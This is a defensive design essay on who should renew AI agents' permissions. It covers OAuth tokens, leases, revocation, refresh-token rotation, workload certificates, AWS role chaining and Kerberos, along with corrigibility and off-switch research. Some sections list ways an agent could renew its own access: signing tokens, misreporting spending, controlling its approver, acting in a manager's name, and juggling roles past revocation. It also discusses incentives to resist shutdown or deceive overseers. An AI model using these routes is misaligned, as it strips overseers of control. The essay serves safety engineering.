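# Who may renew an AI agent's permissions: keeping the renewing authority outside the agent

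## How software permissions are granted, renewed and ended

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to do things such as search databases, send mail and place orders. The service behind each tool allows or refuses an action based on the agent's permissions. Software permissions usually let a program do certain things for some minutes or hours, then lapse unless they are renewed. A person, another program or, in some designs, the program that holds the permission can renew it. Anyone who builds an agent system has to choose one of these options, if only by default.

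Unlike ordinary programs, agents may need permissions that cover plans they have not yet made. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, that users typically give an agent a goal and leave the concrete operations to it. The technology for granting these permissions mostly predates agents. Much of it comes from OAuth, a family of internet standards that give one program limited access to another on somebody's behalf. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, also build on OAuth.

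*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth was meant to replace, in which users gave outside applications their passwords. Each application stored the password and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it. Under OAuth, the application gets its own credential, with its own scope (what it permits) and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without receiving her password.

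### A purchasing agent and its working day

A company runs a purchasing agent that orders office supplies from 09:00 to 17:00 and may spend up to 100 units of the company's money a day. To place an order, the agent must present an access token, a short-lived credential that proves to a service that its holder may do something. Each token lasts 15 minutes, so the eight-hour day requires 32 consecutive tokens, and the permission must be renewed 31 times.

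At 09:05 the agent orders toner for 30 units. The order takes this path:

1. At the start of the day the purchasing manager grants the agent permission to order supplies, up to the limit and until 17:00. She is the principal here, a word for any person, organisation or program that can hold or grant permissions.
2. The issuer, the service that creates and signs credentials, turns her grant into a token that runs from 09:00 to 09:15 and sends it to the agent.
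3. The agent sends its order, with the token attached.
4. The gate, the component that checks a credential and lets an action through or blocks it, examines the token's signature, scope and expiry time.
5. The ordering service buys the toner. 70 units remain.

Hardt calls the company, acting through its manager, the resource owner. The issuer is the authorization server, the agent is the client, and the ordering service with its gate is the resource server. OAuth allows the issuer and the ordering service to be the same server. In the example they are separate machines because several later difficulties arise only when information has to travel between them.

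Most of the checking happens in the fourth step. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* specifies the checks for a token format that many commercial systems use. The gate must confirm that the token comes from the expected issuer, that it names this particular service as its audience (a token for the mail server does not work at the ordering service), that its signature is valid, and that the expiry time in the token has not passed. The gate should then weigh the token's scope together with any other information it has.

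Bertocci recommends signatures that use a pair of keys. The issuer signs each token with a private key and the gate verifies it with a public one, so the gate doesn't need to contact the issuer. The weakness is that anyone who obtains the private key can produce tokens that every gate will accept.

The spending limit is harder to enforce this way than the expiry time. A token can state a limit of 100 units, but its contents don't change after the issuer signs it, so it can't record what the agent spends afterwards. Some component has to keep a running total for the whole day, because if each of the 32 tokens came with a fresh limit of 100, the agent could spend 3,200 units. Even a running total can fail. If 70 units are left and two orders of 40 arrive at the same instant, the gate can compare each order with the same 70 and approve both. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system tracks budgets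 across a session, but they note that its guarantee assumes the gate decides on requests one at a time.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Suppose that at 09:10 the same agent, with the same valid token, asks for the company's salary records. The gate should refuse, even though the agent's identity is in order. Authentication establishes who is acting, while authorization determines whether they may take a particular action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat authentication as necessary but far from sufficient, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. They recommend deciding authorization at each tool call instead of once at the start through a broad credential.

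A token's signature shows who made the token, but not who is presenting it. If the token alone is enough to gain access, a program that has copied the agent's token can use it as easily as the agent can. OAuth allows for further proof from the holder, but Hardt's framework doesn't define that proof.

Having one permission also does not imply having another. The purchasing agent may be allowed to read a supplier's price list but not to forward it to a competing supplier. Zhou and Zhang write of trust boundaries in general that reading a record, passing it to an outside processor and sending out the result each need separate permission.

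A token that names a resource and the actions its holder may take on it is closely related to an older idea, the capability. Capabilities date from the shared computers of the 1960s, which ran many people's programs at once and had to keep them out of each other's memory. Each running program had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a stretch of memory or a device, and stated whether the program could read it, write to it or execute it. The program could use only the objects on its list. The operating system kept the list, and the program referred to entries only by number, so it couldn't forge a new one. An access token is a string of characters that the agent itself holds, so it lacks that protection and relies on a signature to prevent forgery.

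A program could pass capabilities to another program. This is delegation, in which one principal gives some of its permissions to another. The manager delegates when she lets the agent buy supplies. If she may spend 1,000 units and the agent only 100, the agent's permission is an attenuation, a narrower version of hers. OAuth supports attenuation directly, since the issuer can make a token more restrictive than the grant behind it. The agent might then pass an even narrower permission to a helper program that compares prices but buys nothing. Surapani and colleagues divide the possible chain of delegation into five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools at the end.

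### Expiry needs no message, revocation does

The first token expires at 09:15 without anyone having to act. The token contains its end time, and the gate checks that time against its own clock and rejects the token once it has passed. The permission ends on time even if the issuer has crashed or the manager is unreachable.

Bertocci lets the gate accept a token slightly past its expiry time, usually by no more than a few minutes, to allow for differences between clocks. With two minutes of leeway, the agent's 15-minute token can work for up to 17 minutes. A token with an expiry time can also last for months. Going by its timestamps, Bertocci's sample token would last about 245 days.

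Revocation means ending a permission before its set time. Suppose the manager learns at 09:06 that a supplier is a fraud and immediately withdraws the agent's permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains that the effect depends on the kind of token. A self-contained token holds everything the gate needs, so the gate has no reason to contact the issuer and will keep accepting orders until the token expires at 09:15, unless somebody builds a separate channel to notify it of the revocation. If the token only refers to a record that the issuer keeps, the gate has to check with the issuer every time, so the next order fails.

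*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for the gate to check a token with its issuer. The gate sends the token to the issuer and gets back a short reply. The only required field in the reply is whether the token is active, which generally means that this issuer created it, that it hasn't expired and that nobody has revoked it. Checking every order adds to the issuer's load, so the standard allows the gate to store the reply and reuse it, although the stored reply may be out of date. If the gate stored a favourable reply at 09:05 and keeps replies for five minutes, the manager's decision at 09:06 to revoke the token doesn't take effect until 09:10.

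Even a good revocation service has gaps. Lodderstedt and colleagues require the issuer to invalidate a token immediately, but they acknowledge that the change may reach some servers later than others. Their standard requires issuers to support revocation for longer-lived credentials and only recommends it for access tokens. The program that holds the token makes the request, typically because its user has logged out or removed the application, and the issuer refuses a request about a token that belongs to someone else. The manager therefore couldn't use this route to revoke the purchasing agent's token, though the agent could. She would have to rely on whatever controls the issuer offers her, which the standard permits but doesn't describe. A more recent proposal, IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), is an individual draft rather than a finished standard, and it also relies on a web request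 that has to reach a server.

Expiry and revocation do not affect actions the agent has already taken. If the agent places an order at 09:14 and the supplier's system queues it until noon, the order stays in the queue when the agent's token ends at 09:15. Zhou and Zhang count such delayed effects among the main difficulties of controlling agents, since an operation can take effect after the approval under which the agent prepared it has ended. Stopping the order requires either a second check at noon or someone to cancel it.

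### Renewal and rotation

When the first token expires at 09:15 and the agent gets another that lasts until 09:30, both renewal and rotation have taken place. Renewal continues the permission past its original end and involves a decision, however perfunctory. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one that carries the same permission.

Renewal and rotation can each occur without the other. Suppose the issuer suspects at 09:20 that the agent's token, which expires at 09:30, has leaked. It cancels the token and sends a replacement with the same scope and end time. This rotates the credential without giving the agent more time. If the token refers to a record held by the issuer, the issuer can renew the permission without rotation by changing the end time in that record from 09:30 to 09:45, while the agent keeps presenting the same string.

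In the most common OAuth exchange, the holder of a refresh token, a longer-lived credential, trades it for a new access token whose scope, in Hardt's framework, is the same or narrower. The new token has a valid signature and a later end time whether the manager spent ten minutes reviewing the agent's orders or the issuer's software approved the renewal automatically, so the gate can't distinguish the two cases.

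The manager's grant also has an absolute end, 17:00, past which no renewal can extend the permission. The issuer has to check every new token against that time, or it will issue a 33rd token after the 32nd.

### The lease

A permission that ends at a set time unless it is renewed is called a lease, and the agent's 15-minute permission is one. The term comes from Gray and Cheriton (1989). *Leases* defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton were concerned with file caches rather than security. A file cache holds local copies of files so that a workstation needn't fetch them from the central server every time.

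A cached copy of a file is only useful while it matches the original, so the server grants the workstation a lease, which guarantees that nobody will change the file during the term without the workstation's approval. In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation fetches the typesetting program latex with a ten-second lease. If it runs the program again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server first. If someone tries to install a new version before the lease expires, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If a leaseholder doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire before allowing the change.

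Gray and Cheriton compare this with two older methods, which they treat as leases of zero and infinite length. Some systems checked with the server at every use, which loaded the server heavily. The later version of the Andrew file system let workstations keep their copies indefinitely and relied on the server to notify them of changes. If the connection failed, a workstation could go on using an outdated file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Tokens involve the same trade-off. A gate that queries the issuer for every order adds load to the issuer, while one that waits for notice of a revocation may keep accepting a revoked token if the notice doesn't arrive. A short term gets most of the benefit of both methods. In Gray and Cheriton's model, which used figures from a trace of a single workstation, a ten-second term cut the checking traffic to a tenth.

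All of this rests on clocks. The holder must stop before the server considers the lease over, so Gray and Cheriton shorten the term on the holder's side:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term that the server grants and t_c is the term on which the holder may rely. The server's message takes m_prop to travel and m_proc to process at each end, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. This allowance shortens the holder's term, whereas in Bertocci's rules for tokens it gives the holder extra minutes after the token expires. A token is also checked outside the agent, while in the file cache the holder's own software checks the clock and stops using the copy.

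This was reasonable for the failures Gray and Cheriton considered, which were workstation crashes, server crashes and lost messages. They exclude Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves in arbitrary and possibly misleading ways, and they mention a faulty clock as one example. The client usually decides when to request an extension. It may ask early to avoid a delay at the next use, in which case an idle workstation will keep extending leases on files that nobody is reading. Leaving requests to the client works well when the client crashes or becomes unreachable, because its requests stop arriving, its leases lapse, and the server can carry on without finding out what went wrong. The paper has no procedure for a client that is running well and asks on time but ought to be stopped.

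Gray and Cheriton describe one case in which the server extends leases without a client requesting it. Commands, libraries and other standard system files accounted for almost half of all reads in the trace and none of the writes. For these files, the server sends extensions to all clients at regular intervals. When someone wants to replace such a file, the server leaves it out of the next round, and the change goes through as soon as the last extension has expired. Gray and Cheriton chose this approach so that the server would not have to contact many clients and process their replies each time a file changes.

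## Why the power to renew should lie outside the agent

To stop an agent that is running well and asks for renewal on time, somebody other than the agent has to be able to refuse. The principle that the power to renew should lie outside the agent has two conditions:

1. The permission lapses by a known time unless a party outside the agent decides that it should continue.
2. The agent can neither produce that decision nor replace it with something else that the gate will accept.

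The renewal authority is the outside party that decides whether to renew an agent's permission. An agent that can extend its permission without such a decision has the power of self-renewal, no matter when its tokens expire.

### Why an expiry date is not enough

If the issuer grants every request for renewal, the purchasing agent's 32 tokens allow exactly what one eight-hour token would allow. Without the absolute end at 17:00, they would allow as much as a token with no expiry date. Short tokens still limit a thief who copies one and can't renew it, but they limit the agent only if somebody can refuse to renew them.

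The agent must also be unable to get around the manager's refusal. If the manager refuses to renew at 10:00 but the agent can get a valid token by another route, the gate will still let the agent through.

When both conditions hold, they limit how long the agent can keep using the permission. If the renewal authority last approved the permission at time t for a term T, and the gate allows a clock leeway of δ, the gate accepts nothing from the agent after t + T + δ. With a last approval at 10:00, a 15-minute term and two minutes of leeway, the cutoff is 10:17. An agent that renews its own permission can reset t at any time, so it has no final cutoff. The time limit doesn't limit damage before the cutoff, since the agent can spend whatever remains of its 100 units in those 17 minutes.

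None of this assumes that the agent wants to stay in operation. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a simulation in which very small controllers steer a body around a virtual Petri dish. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. No controller receives a goal or a reward. In one version of the dish, the controllers evolved to push the body constantly backward, which held it just inside the feeding area, although steering by the sensors would have worked better.

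If developers keep whichever agents last longest, behaviour that secures renewals could spread in the same way. That is an extrapolation from three runs per condition with one kind of simulated body. Shkolnikov argues that an adaptive system must not be able to create credentials or enlarge its own permissions, but says the experiment did not test the risk of agents overreaching their authority.

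### Five ways an agent can come to hold the power

The most direct way for an agent to renew its own permissions is to use the issuer's private signing key, which it may have perhaps because an engineer installed the issuer and the purchasing agent on the same machine. At 09:15 the agent writes itself a token that runs until 09:30, or until the end of next year, and signs it. The gate finds the signature valid and lets the order through. The 17:00 end time no longer applies either, because the issuer was supposed to check new tokens against it.

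The agent may instead hold a secret that the issuer always accepts. A refresh token is such a secret if the issuer's software exchanges it for a new access token on every request and checks nothing else. The manager then decides once, at 09:00, and no one makes a further decision at any of the 31 renewals. If the issuer enforces the 17:00 end, she still has a real decision to make once a day, but within the day the agent renews its own permission, so in practice the 15-minute permission lasts eight hours.

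An issuer that does check something may get its evidence from the agent. Suppose it renews only while spending is within budget, but relies on the agent to report the day's spending. The agent can then get a renewal by reporting a low enough figure, whether through dishonesty or because a faulty counter misses half the orders. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which proposes that agents earn wider authority beneath a fixed ceiling, accepts success rates and incident records from inside a session as support for a judgement of reliability. A security claim, however, needs outside evidence, such as an independent audit, an authorised countersignature or an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. For the purchasing agent, the issuer could start by checking the ordering service's own record of purchases.

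The result is the same if an agent controls its approver. For example, a program called "compliance reviewer" may have to approve each renewal of a purchasing agent's permissions, but if the agent starts that program and writes its instructions, the agent is approving itself. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, call this self-certification. In their example, several certifiers with different names approve a changed agent, but one party controls the agent and all the certifiers. Zhu and Wang therefore judge a certifier's independence by its control root, the party that ultimately controls the key, account or process, rather than by its name. They prove that their protocol prevents self-certification, assuming the system identifies control roots correctly. Their prototype takes the control roots from a fixed list and does not authenticate the caller.

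A human approver offers no protection if the agent can act in her name. If the purchasing agent also handles the manager's email, and she renews its permissions by clicking a link in an email, the agent can click the link itself.

Lastly, an agent with administrator rights on the issuer can change the issuer's policy or clock. It can shorten the rule "renew if spending is below 100" to "renew", or raise the token lifetime from 15 minutes to a year. It could also slow the clock so that it reaches 17:00 late, although a gate with its own accurate clock would reject the resulting tokens as expired.

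Zhu and Wang's design keeps the register of agent versions, the ledger of permissions and budgets, the list of accepted control roots and the gate where the agent cannot modify them. These components can run as separate processes or together as one isolated service.

### Independent approval need not be human approval

A policy engine, a program that applies written rules to each request, can be a proper renewal authority. It might run on a machine the purchasing agent can't administer, read the day's spending from the ordering service, and refuse renewal once spending reaches 100 units or a supplier appears on a fraud list. No human takes part in the 31 renewals, but the agent still can't renew its own permissions. The engine's weakness is that it refuses only for reasons somebody wrote down beforehand.

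Suppose the manager approves every renewal herself, based on a message from the agent saying that all its orders were proper. She is a separate person and can refuse, but the agent still supplies the evidence that determines her decision.

Another advantage of automatic renewal is that it can happen often. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats authority as a reversible state that current evidence and policy must keep justifying. A permission can become inappropriate even if the agent hasn't changed, for instance because a service it depends on has degraded, a security control has failed or the organisation has become less willing to take risks. A program can check for such changes every 15 minutes, which is probably more often than a busy manager would.

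*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automatically revoking an agent's access rights when it no longer maintains the required trust metrics. The scheme's independence from the agent depends on who measures those metrics. If they come from the agent's own logs, the agent supplies the evidence for its own renewal.

Outside institutions can gather their own evidence about an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a scheme in which a developer who wants a certificate for a certain level of autonomy submits the agent to a third party, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, with a written case that it behaves as that level requires. The third party then runs private evaluations of the agent. If the agent's specifications or operating environment change, the developer has to repeat the procedure to keep the certificate. Unlike renewal by date, this depends on somebody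 noticing the change.

### Precedents in computing, bookkeeping and government

Roger Needham pointed out in 1973 that a protection mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. Different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Banks use the same arrangement for safe-deposit boxes. By 1975 this principle was known in computer security as separation of privilege. Outside renewal applies it over time, since the agent has permissions for the current 15 minutes but needs the renewal authority to grant them for the next 15.

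Bookkeeping has an older version of this principle, which David Clark and David Wilson brought into computer security in 1987 as separation of duty, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Their example also concerns purchasing. One person authorises an order, others record the arrival of the goods and the invoice, and another authorises payment. Anyone who did all of this could order from a fictitious company and pay it without receiving anything. Clark and Wilson also bar anyone who certifies a program from running it. Their safeguard fails if the people conspire, and two AI agents under one control root should be counted as one person.

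The closest precedent for a power that lapses by default is the constitutional treatment of armies. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. In the same year Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which allowed courts martial to punish mutiny and desertion but expired within the year. Parliament then renewed it, usually annually, until 1879. The Crown commanded the army but could not extend the Act. Parliament let the Act lapse from 1698 to 1702, yet a smaller army remained. The lapse removed a legal power over soldiers but did not disband them, which required a separate decision. Similarly, the expiry of an agent's token stops the agent only where a system rejects the expired token.

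The US Constitution lets Congress raise and support armies but limits any appropriation for them to two years. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* No. 26 that this would oblige Congress, at least every two years, to debate whether to keep an army and to vote on the question openly. An army can't vote itself funds, but it may be able to control the people who do. In December 1648, Colonel Pride's soldiers kept members who opposed the army's demands out of the House of Commons.

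### Agents disposed to accept correction

Outside renewal restricts what an agent can do, while research on corrigibility aims at an agent that is disposed to accept correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. Such an agent does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves their control when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

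Agents do not have this disposition by default. Soares and colleagues consider agents that maximise expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for outcomes. For almost any such score, the agent has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run.

Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It should follow a normal utility function U_N if nobody presses the button and a shutdown function U_S if somebody does. If shutting down scores too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it scores too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it. Soares and colleagues examine a correction called utility indifference:

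U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it
f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action and E is the expected value. The term f makes both cases equally good in expectation, so the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button and will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press.

The agent won't give up even a little U_N to make sure that the machines and successors it builds also obey the shutdown button. It can even gain by arranging its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, or 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The term f then compensates the agent for shutdown as though it had won the toss, so its expected utility rises to 10.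 Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the problem was wide open. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defended agents that aim at their own shutdown and argued that such agents need not manipulate people into shutting them down.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derive deference from uncertainty. A robot can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot wants to maximise value for the human but is unsure of U. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

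Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. To take invented numbers, let the robot believe that U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A human who always judges correctly allows only the good action, which makes waiting worth 7, so Δ is 3. A human who allows good actions 60% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time makes waiting worth only 3. Then Δ is −1 and the robot does better to bypass her.

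For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

where π′(U) is the rate at which the human's approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. If her approval tends to rise with value, a more uncertain robot has more reason to wait. A robot that is certain of U waits only for a perfectly rational human. Sometimes that is desirable, as with a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The model also covers only one decision and makes the human the robot's sole source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

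An outside gate, if it holds, removes the agent's option of bypassing the human. The robot facing the error-prone human would have to wait and accept an expected value of 3 instead of 4, so a renewal authority with poor judgement can lead to worse outcomes. But the structural approach works whatever the agent's goals are and however sure it is of them, as long as it can't defeat the issuer, the gate or the approver.

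Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't, because a smarter-than-human agent might find a way around limits that looked solid to the people who set them. A lease makes resistance harder but doesn't remove this danger. An agent with a shutdown button can keep running by blocking the signal, while an agent on a lease needs repeated approval. It still has a reason to deceive whoever decides. Corrigibility would remove that reason, but it requires a reliable way to build the disposition, which utility indifference doesn't provide. A designer can pursue both corrigibility and outside renewal, since an outside refusal still works on an agent whose disposition turned out wrong.

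### Does prompt revocation make expiry unnecessary?

An end time is useful even if the manager can revoke a permission at once. Without one, stopping the agent depends on somebody noticing a problem, deciding to act and getting a message to every gate. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an owner revokes an agent's permission while one of the agent's copies is offline. A descendant of that copy may later present a stored grant that the revocation never reached.

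The objection is stronger if the gate checks each order with the issuer, so that revocation works immediately. But if the gate lets an order through when the issuer doesn't answer, anything that cuts the connection keeps the permission in force. If the gate instead refuses the order, the permission lapses by default, and each answer from the issuer renews it for a single order. In Gray and Cheriton's terms, this is a lease of zero length, so the design still has expiry.

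Revocation and expiry still differ in who has to act. Without an end time, the issuer's record stays active until somebody changes it, so a permission that nobody reviews can last for years. An end time forces somebody to decide whether to renew the permission, much as Hamilton expected the two-year limit to force a decision on Congress. This advantage disappears if the renewal authority approves every request without reviewing it. Revocation remains useful alongside expiry because it can stop the agent within seconds if the revocation message arrives. Neither can undo what the agent has already done, and as Zhou and Zhang point out, nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient.

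### Who renews the renewer?

The manager who renews the agent's permission holds one herself, which the finance director renews. The director's authority comes from the board. Either this chain of renewers never ends, or it ends with a party whose authority nobody renews.

The principle requires that the chain of authority never lead back to the agent. The chain can end at any party whose decisions the agent can't make or replace. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* an agent can earn higher levels of authority, but all of them must stay below a limit that no level allows it to change. Zhu and Wang also assume that the original grant comes from an outside source. Their proofs concern what happens to that authority afterwards and can't establish that its source deserves trust.

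By the 1970s, designers of shared computers had faced the same regress with the lists that record who may use a file. Each list needs a rule about who may change it, and someone must have the power to change that rule. In hierarchical systems, a higher list governed changes to each lower one, up to a first list controlled by the system administrator. This ended the regress but left the administrator's power unchecked. Proposed remedies included delaying each change by a day or requiring a second person to request the same change. Shared control of the root authority over an agent's permissions serves the same purpose.

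A chain of authority that loops back to the agent is worse than one whose top nobody checks. Suppose the company's purchasing agent also maintains the staff directory under another account name, and the issuer uses that directory to look up the purchasing manager, who approves the agent's renewals. The agent can then appoint its own approver. Nobody would discover this from the agent's token, which has a valid signature and a 15-minute life. An auditor would have to follow the chain up from the agent and check who can change each link.

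## Credentials that renew themselves

In most systems today, the program that holds a credential also requests the next one. Whether that amounts to self-renewal depends on the issuer. AI agents mostly use renewal mechanisms built for web applications, servers and office networks. These mechanisms differ in what the issuer checks and in whether there is a final expiry that renewal cannot extend.

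### OAuth refresh tokens

The purchasing agent receives a refresh token along with its first access token at 09:00, and every 15 minutes it sends the refresh token to the issuer to get a new access token. It never sends the refresh token to the ordering service. In Hardt's framework, the issuer may include a new refresh token in its reply. If it doesn't, the agent uses the same refresh token all day.

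The agent starts each exchange, and the issuer checks the agent's identity and the token itself. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, covers these checks in its *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025). The refresh token must belong to the program that presents it, and the issuer should authenticate that program where possible. The token must also stay within the scope and services the resource owner agreed to. An issuer can add other checks, such as whether the manager who made the grant still works for the company, but the guidance doesn't require them.

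OAuth 2.0 also does not require the exchanges ever to stop. Watson (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* that the framework has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as typically long-lasting. Many issuers have since shortened their lifetimes. Watson's text, a working-group draft from May 2026 and not yet a standard, would have issuers tell the client how long it may hold a refresh token without exchanging it, and when the user's authorization ends. No token may outlast that authorization.

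In Watson's example, the issuer requires a client to refresh its token at least every 7 days, and the user has granted access for 10. If the client refreshes on day 2, the response shows 7 days until it must refresh again and 8 days until the authorization ends. A refresh on day 7 shows 3 days for both, because the token cannot outlast the authorization. The issuer refuses a client that first tries to refresh on day 8, even though the user's grant has two days left.

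Only the second limit is absolute. The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, but the purchasing agent refreshes every 15 minutes and is never inactive. An idle limit catches an agent that has crashed or been switched off, but not one that is still running after everyone has forgotten about it.

Watson's draft states that refresh tokens do not renew an authorization and only yield new access tokens within it. That description is fair when the authorization ends in ten days, but the draft also lets an issuer set an end ten years away or none at all. Under such a grant, the agent in effect renews its own permission. Watson also describes a settings page where the user can extend a grant before it expires, and the agent discovers the later end time at its next exchange. In this case an outside party renews the permission, as long as the agent can't operate the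 settings page.

An agent may not need a refresh token. Hardt's framework has a client credentials method, typically for programs that act on their own behalf, in which a program presents its identifier and secret to get an access token, and can do so again whenever the token expires. No user takes part, and the arrangement lasts until somebody changes the secret or removes the program's registration. Withholding refresh tokens also doesn't necessarily make the user take part in renewal. The IETF notes that a client without one can repeat the original authorization procedure, and that the issuer may use browser cookies and stored consents to make this convenient. If the agent controls a browser in which the manager is logged in, the procedure may finish without her noticing.

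### What rotation protects against

A thief who steals a refresh token can use it to get new access tokens for as long as it works. The IETF therefore requires protection against stolen refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that can't securely store a secret of their own, such as a phone app. The issuer can either tie the refresh token to a cryptographic key held by one copy of the program, so that the token is useless without the key, or rotate the token, replacing it with a new one at every exchange.

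Suppose the purchasing agent holds refresh token R1 and a thief copies it at 10:05. Rotation then works as follows:

1. At 10:15 the agent exchanges R1 for a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. The issuer marks R1 as used and remembers that R2 replaced it.
2. At 10:20 the thief presents R1.
3. The issuer sees a refresh token that has already been used, concludes that two parties hold it, and revokes R2.
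4. The agent's next refresh fails, and the manager has to authorize it again.

If the thief moves first, at 10:10, he receives R2, and the agent sets off the alarm at 10:15 by presenting R1. The issuer can't distinguish the thief from the agent in either case, so it cuts off both. If the gate doesn't check with the issuer, the thief may still use the access token he obtained at 10:10 until it expires at 10:25.

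The alarm works only if both the agent and the thief use the token. If the company switches the agent off at 10:06 without revoking anything, the thief can exchange R1 for R2, R2 for R3 and so on without setting off the alarm, because nobody else presents an old token. He can continue until the chain of tokens reaches an absolute expiry time or is revoked.

Now suppose there is no thief. At 11:00 the company decides to buy its supplies through a wholesaler and no longer needs the agent, but nobody tells the issuer. At 11:15 the agent presents its newest refresh token, which nobody else has used. The token passes the issuer's checks, so the issuer supplies the next pair of tokens. Rotation can detect a second holder, but it can't detect that the only holder should no longer have the permission. Tying the token to a cryptographic key doesn't help either, since the agent has the key.

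### Workload certificates

Large computer systems run thousands of programs that need to prove their identity to one another. SPIFFE is a set of standards for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them, usually as short-lived certificates. An administrator first registers each program on the SPIRE server, with an entry that states which identity a program with certain characteristics should receive. SPIRE also runs a helper on every machine. (Its official name is the SPIRE agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

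According to *Workload Identity* by SecureW2, a security vendor, the helper examines the program from outside, without first requiring it to prove its own identity. It uses evidence such as the program's process ID, its service account and the cloud platform's data about the machine. If these match the entry, the program gets its certificate. Before the certificate expires, the helper fetches a new one and alerts the programs that depend on it.

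Credentials typically last minutes or hours, according to SecureW2. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* describes how an administrator sets their lifetimes in the server's configuration. hoop.dev, which makes an access gateway, suggests five minutes for one kind of SPIFFE token. A common tool refreshes tokens at about half their lifetime, so a program with a five-minute token gets a new one roughly every two and a half minutes.

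This is better than an OAuth refresh in one respect, because the program supplies none of the evidence. An AI agent that can't tamper with the helper, the machine's operating system or the server can't strengthen its own case for renewal. But the helper establishes only that the same program is still running in the same place, so an agent whose project ended last month still passes the check every two and a half minutes. To stop the renewals, an administrator has to delete the entry, after which the last certificate expires on schedule. The entry has no end date unless an administrator sets one, and SPIRE's manual describes that option as a data management feature, not a security one.

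A workload certificate also proves only identity. Each service decides separately what that identity may do, so a service can withdraw the agent's permission to order supplies while its certificate continues to renew.

### Cloud roles and role chaining

On a cloud platform, a role is a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program asks a token service for a session in a role. The service checks the program's current credentials and the role's trust policy, which lists who may use the role, and returns temporary credentials. A session lasts between 15 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the role's settings and the request. Nobody can extend a session, but the program can ask for another, and the service repeats the checks. If an administrator has attached a role to a virtual machine, the platform prepares fresh credentials before the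 old ones expire, and programs on the machine only have to collect them.

Role chaining means using a session in one role to open a session in another. AWS limits each chained session to one hour, even if the role otherwise allows twelve. The limit applies to each session, not to the chain as a whole. Suppose the purchasing agent is in role A, and roles A and B can each open sessions in the other. The agent can switch between them every 50 minutes indefinitely. It can continue even after an administrator deletes the long-lived key it first used to enter role A, because each new session depends only on the previous one.

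Security researchers call this role juggling. It can also defeat AWS's standard way of revoking a role's sessions, which is to attach a rule that rejects every session opened before a set time. If the agent is in role B when the administrator revokes role A's sessions, it can open a new session in role A afterward, and the rule won't reject that session because it began after the cutoff. The administrator also has to break the loop between the two roles.

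### Kerberos tickets

Kerberos, which MIT developed in the 1980s for its campus network, is still the usual way to log in to Windows networks. Its credentials are called tickets, and Neuman, Yu and colleagues explain why some are renewable in their 2005 definition of the current version. A thief can use a long-lived ticket until it expires. A program that instead requests a series of short-lived tickets needs constant access to the user's secret key, and theft of the key would be worse than theft of a ticket.

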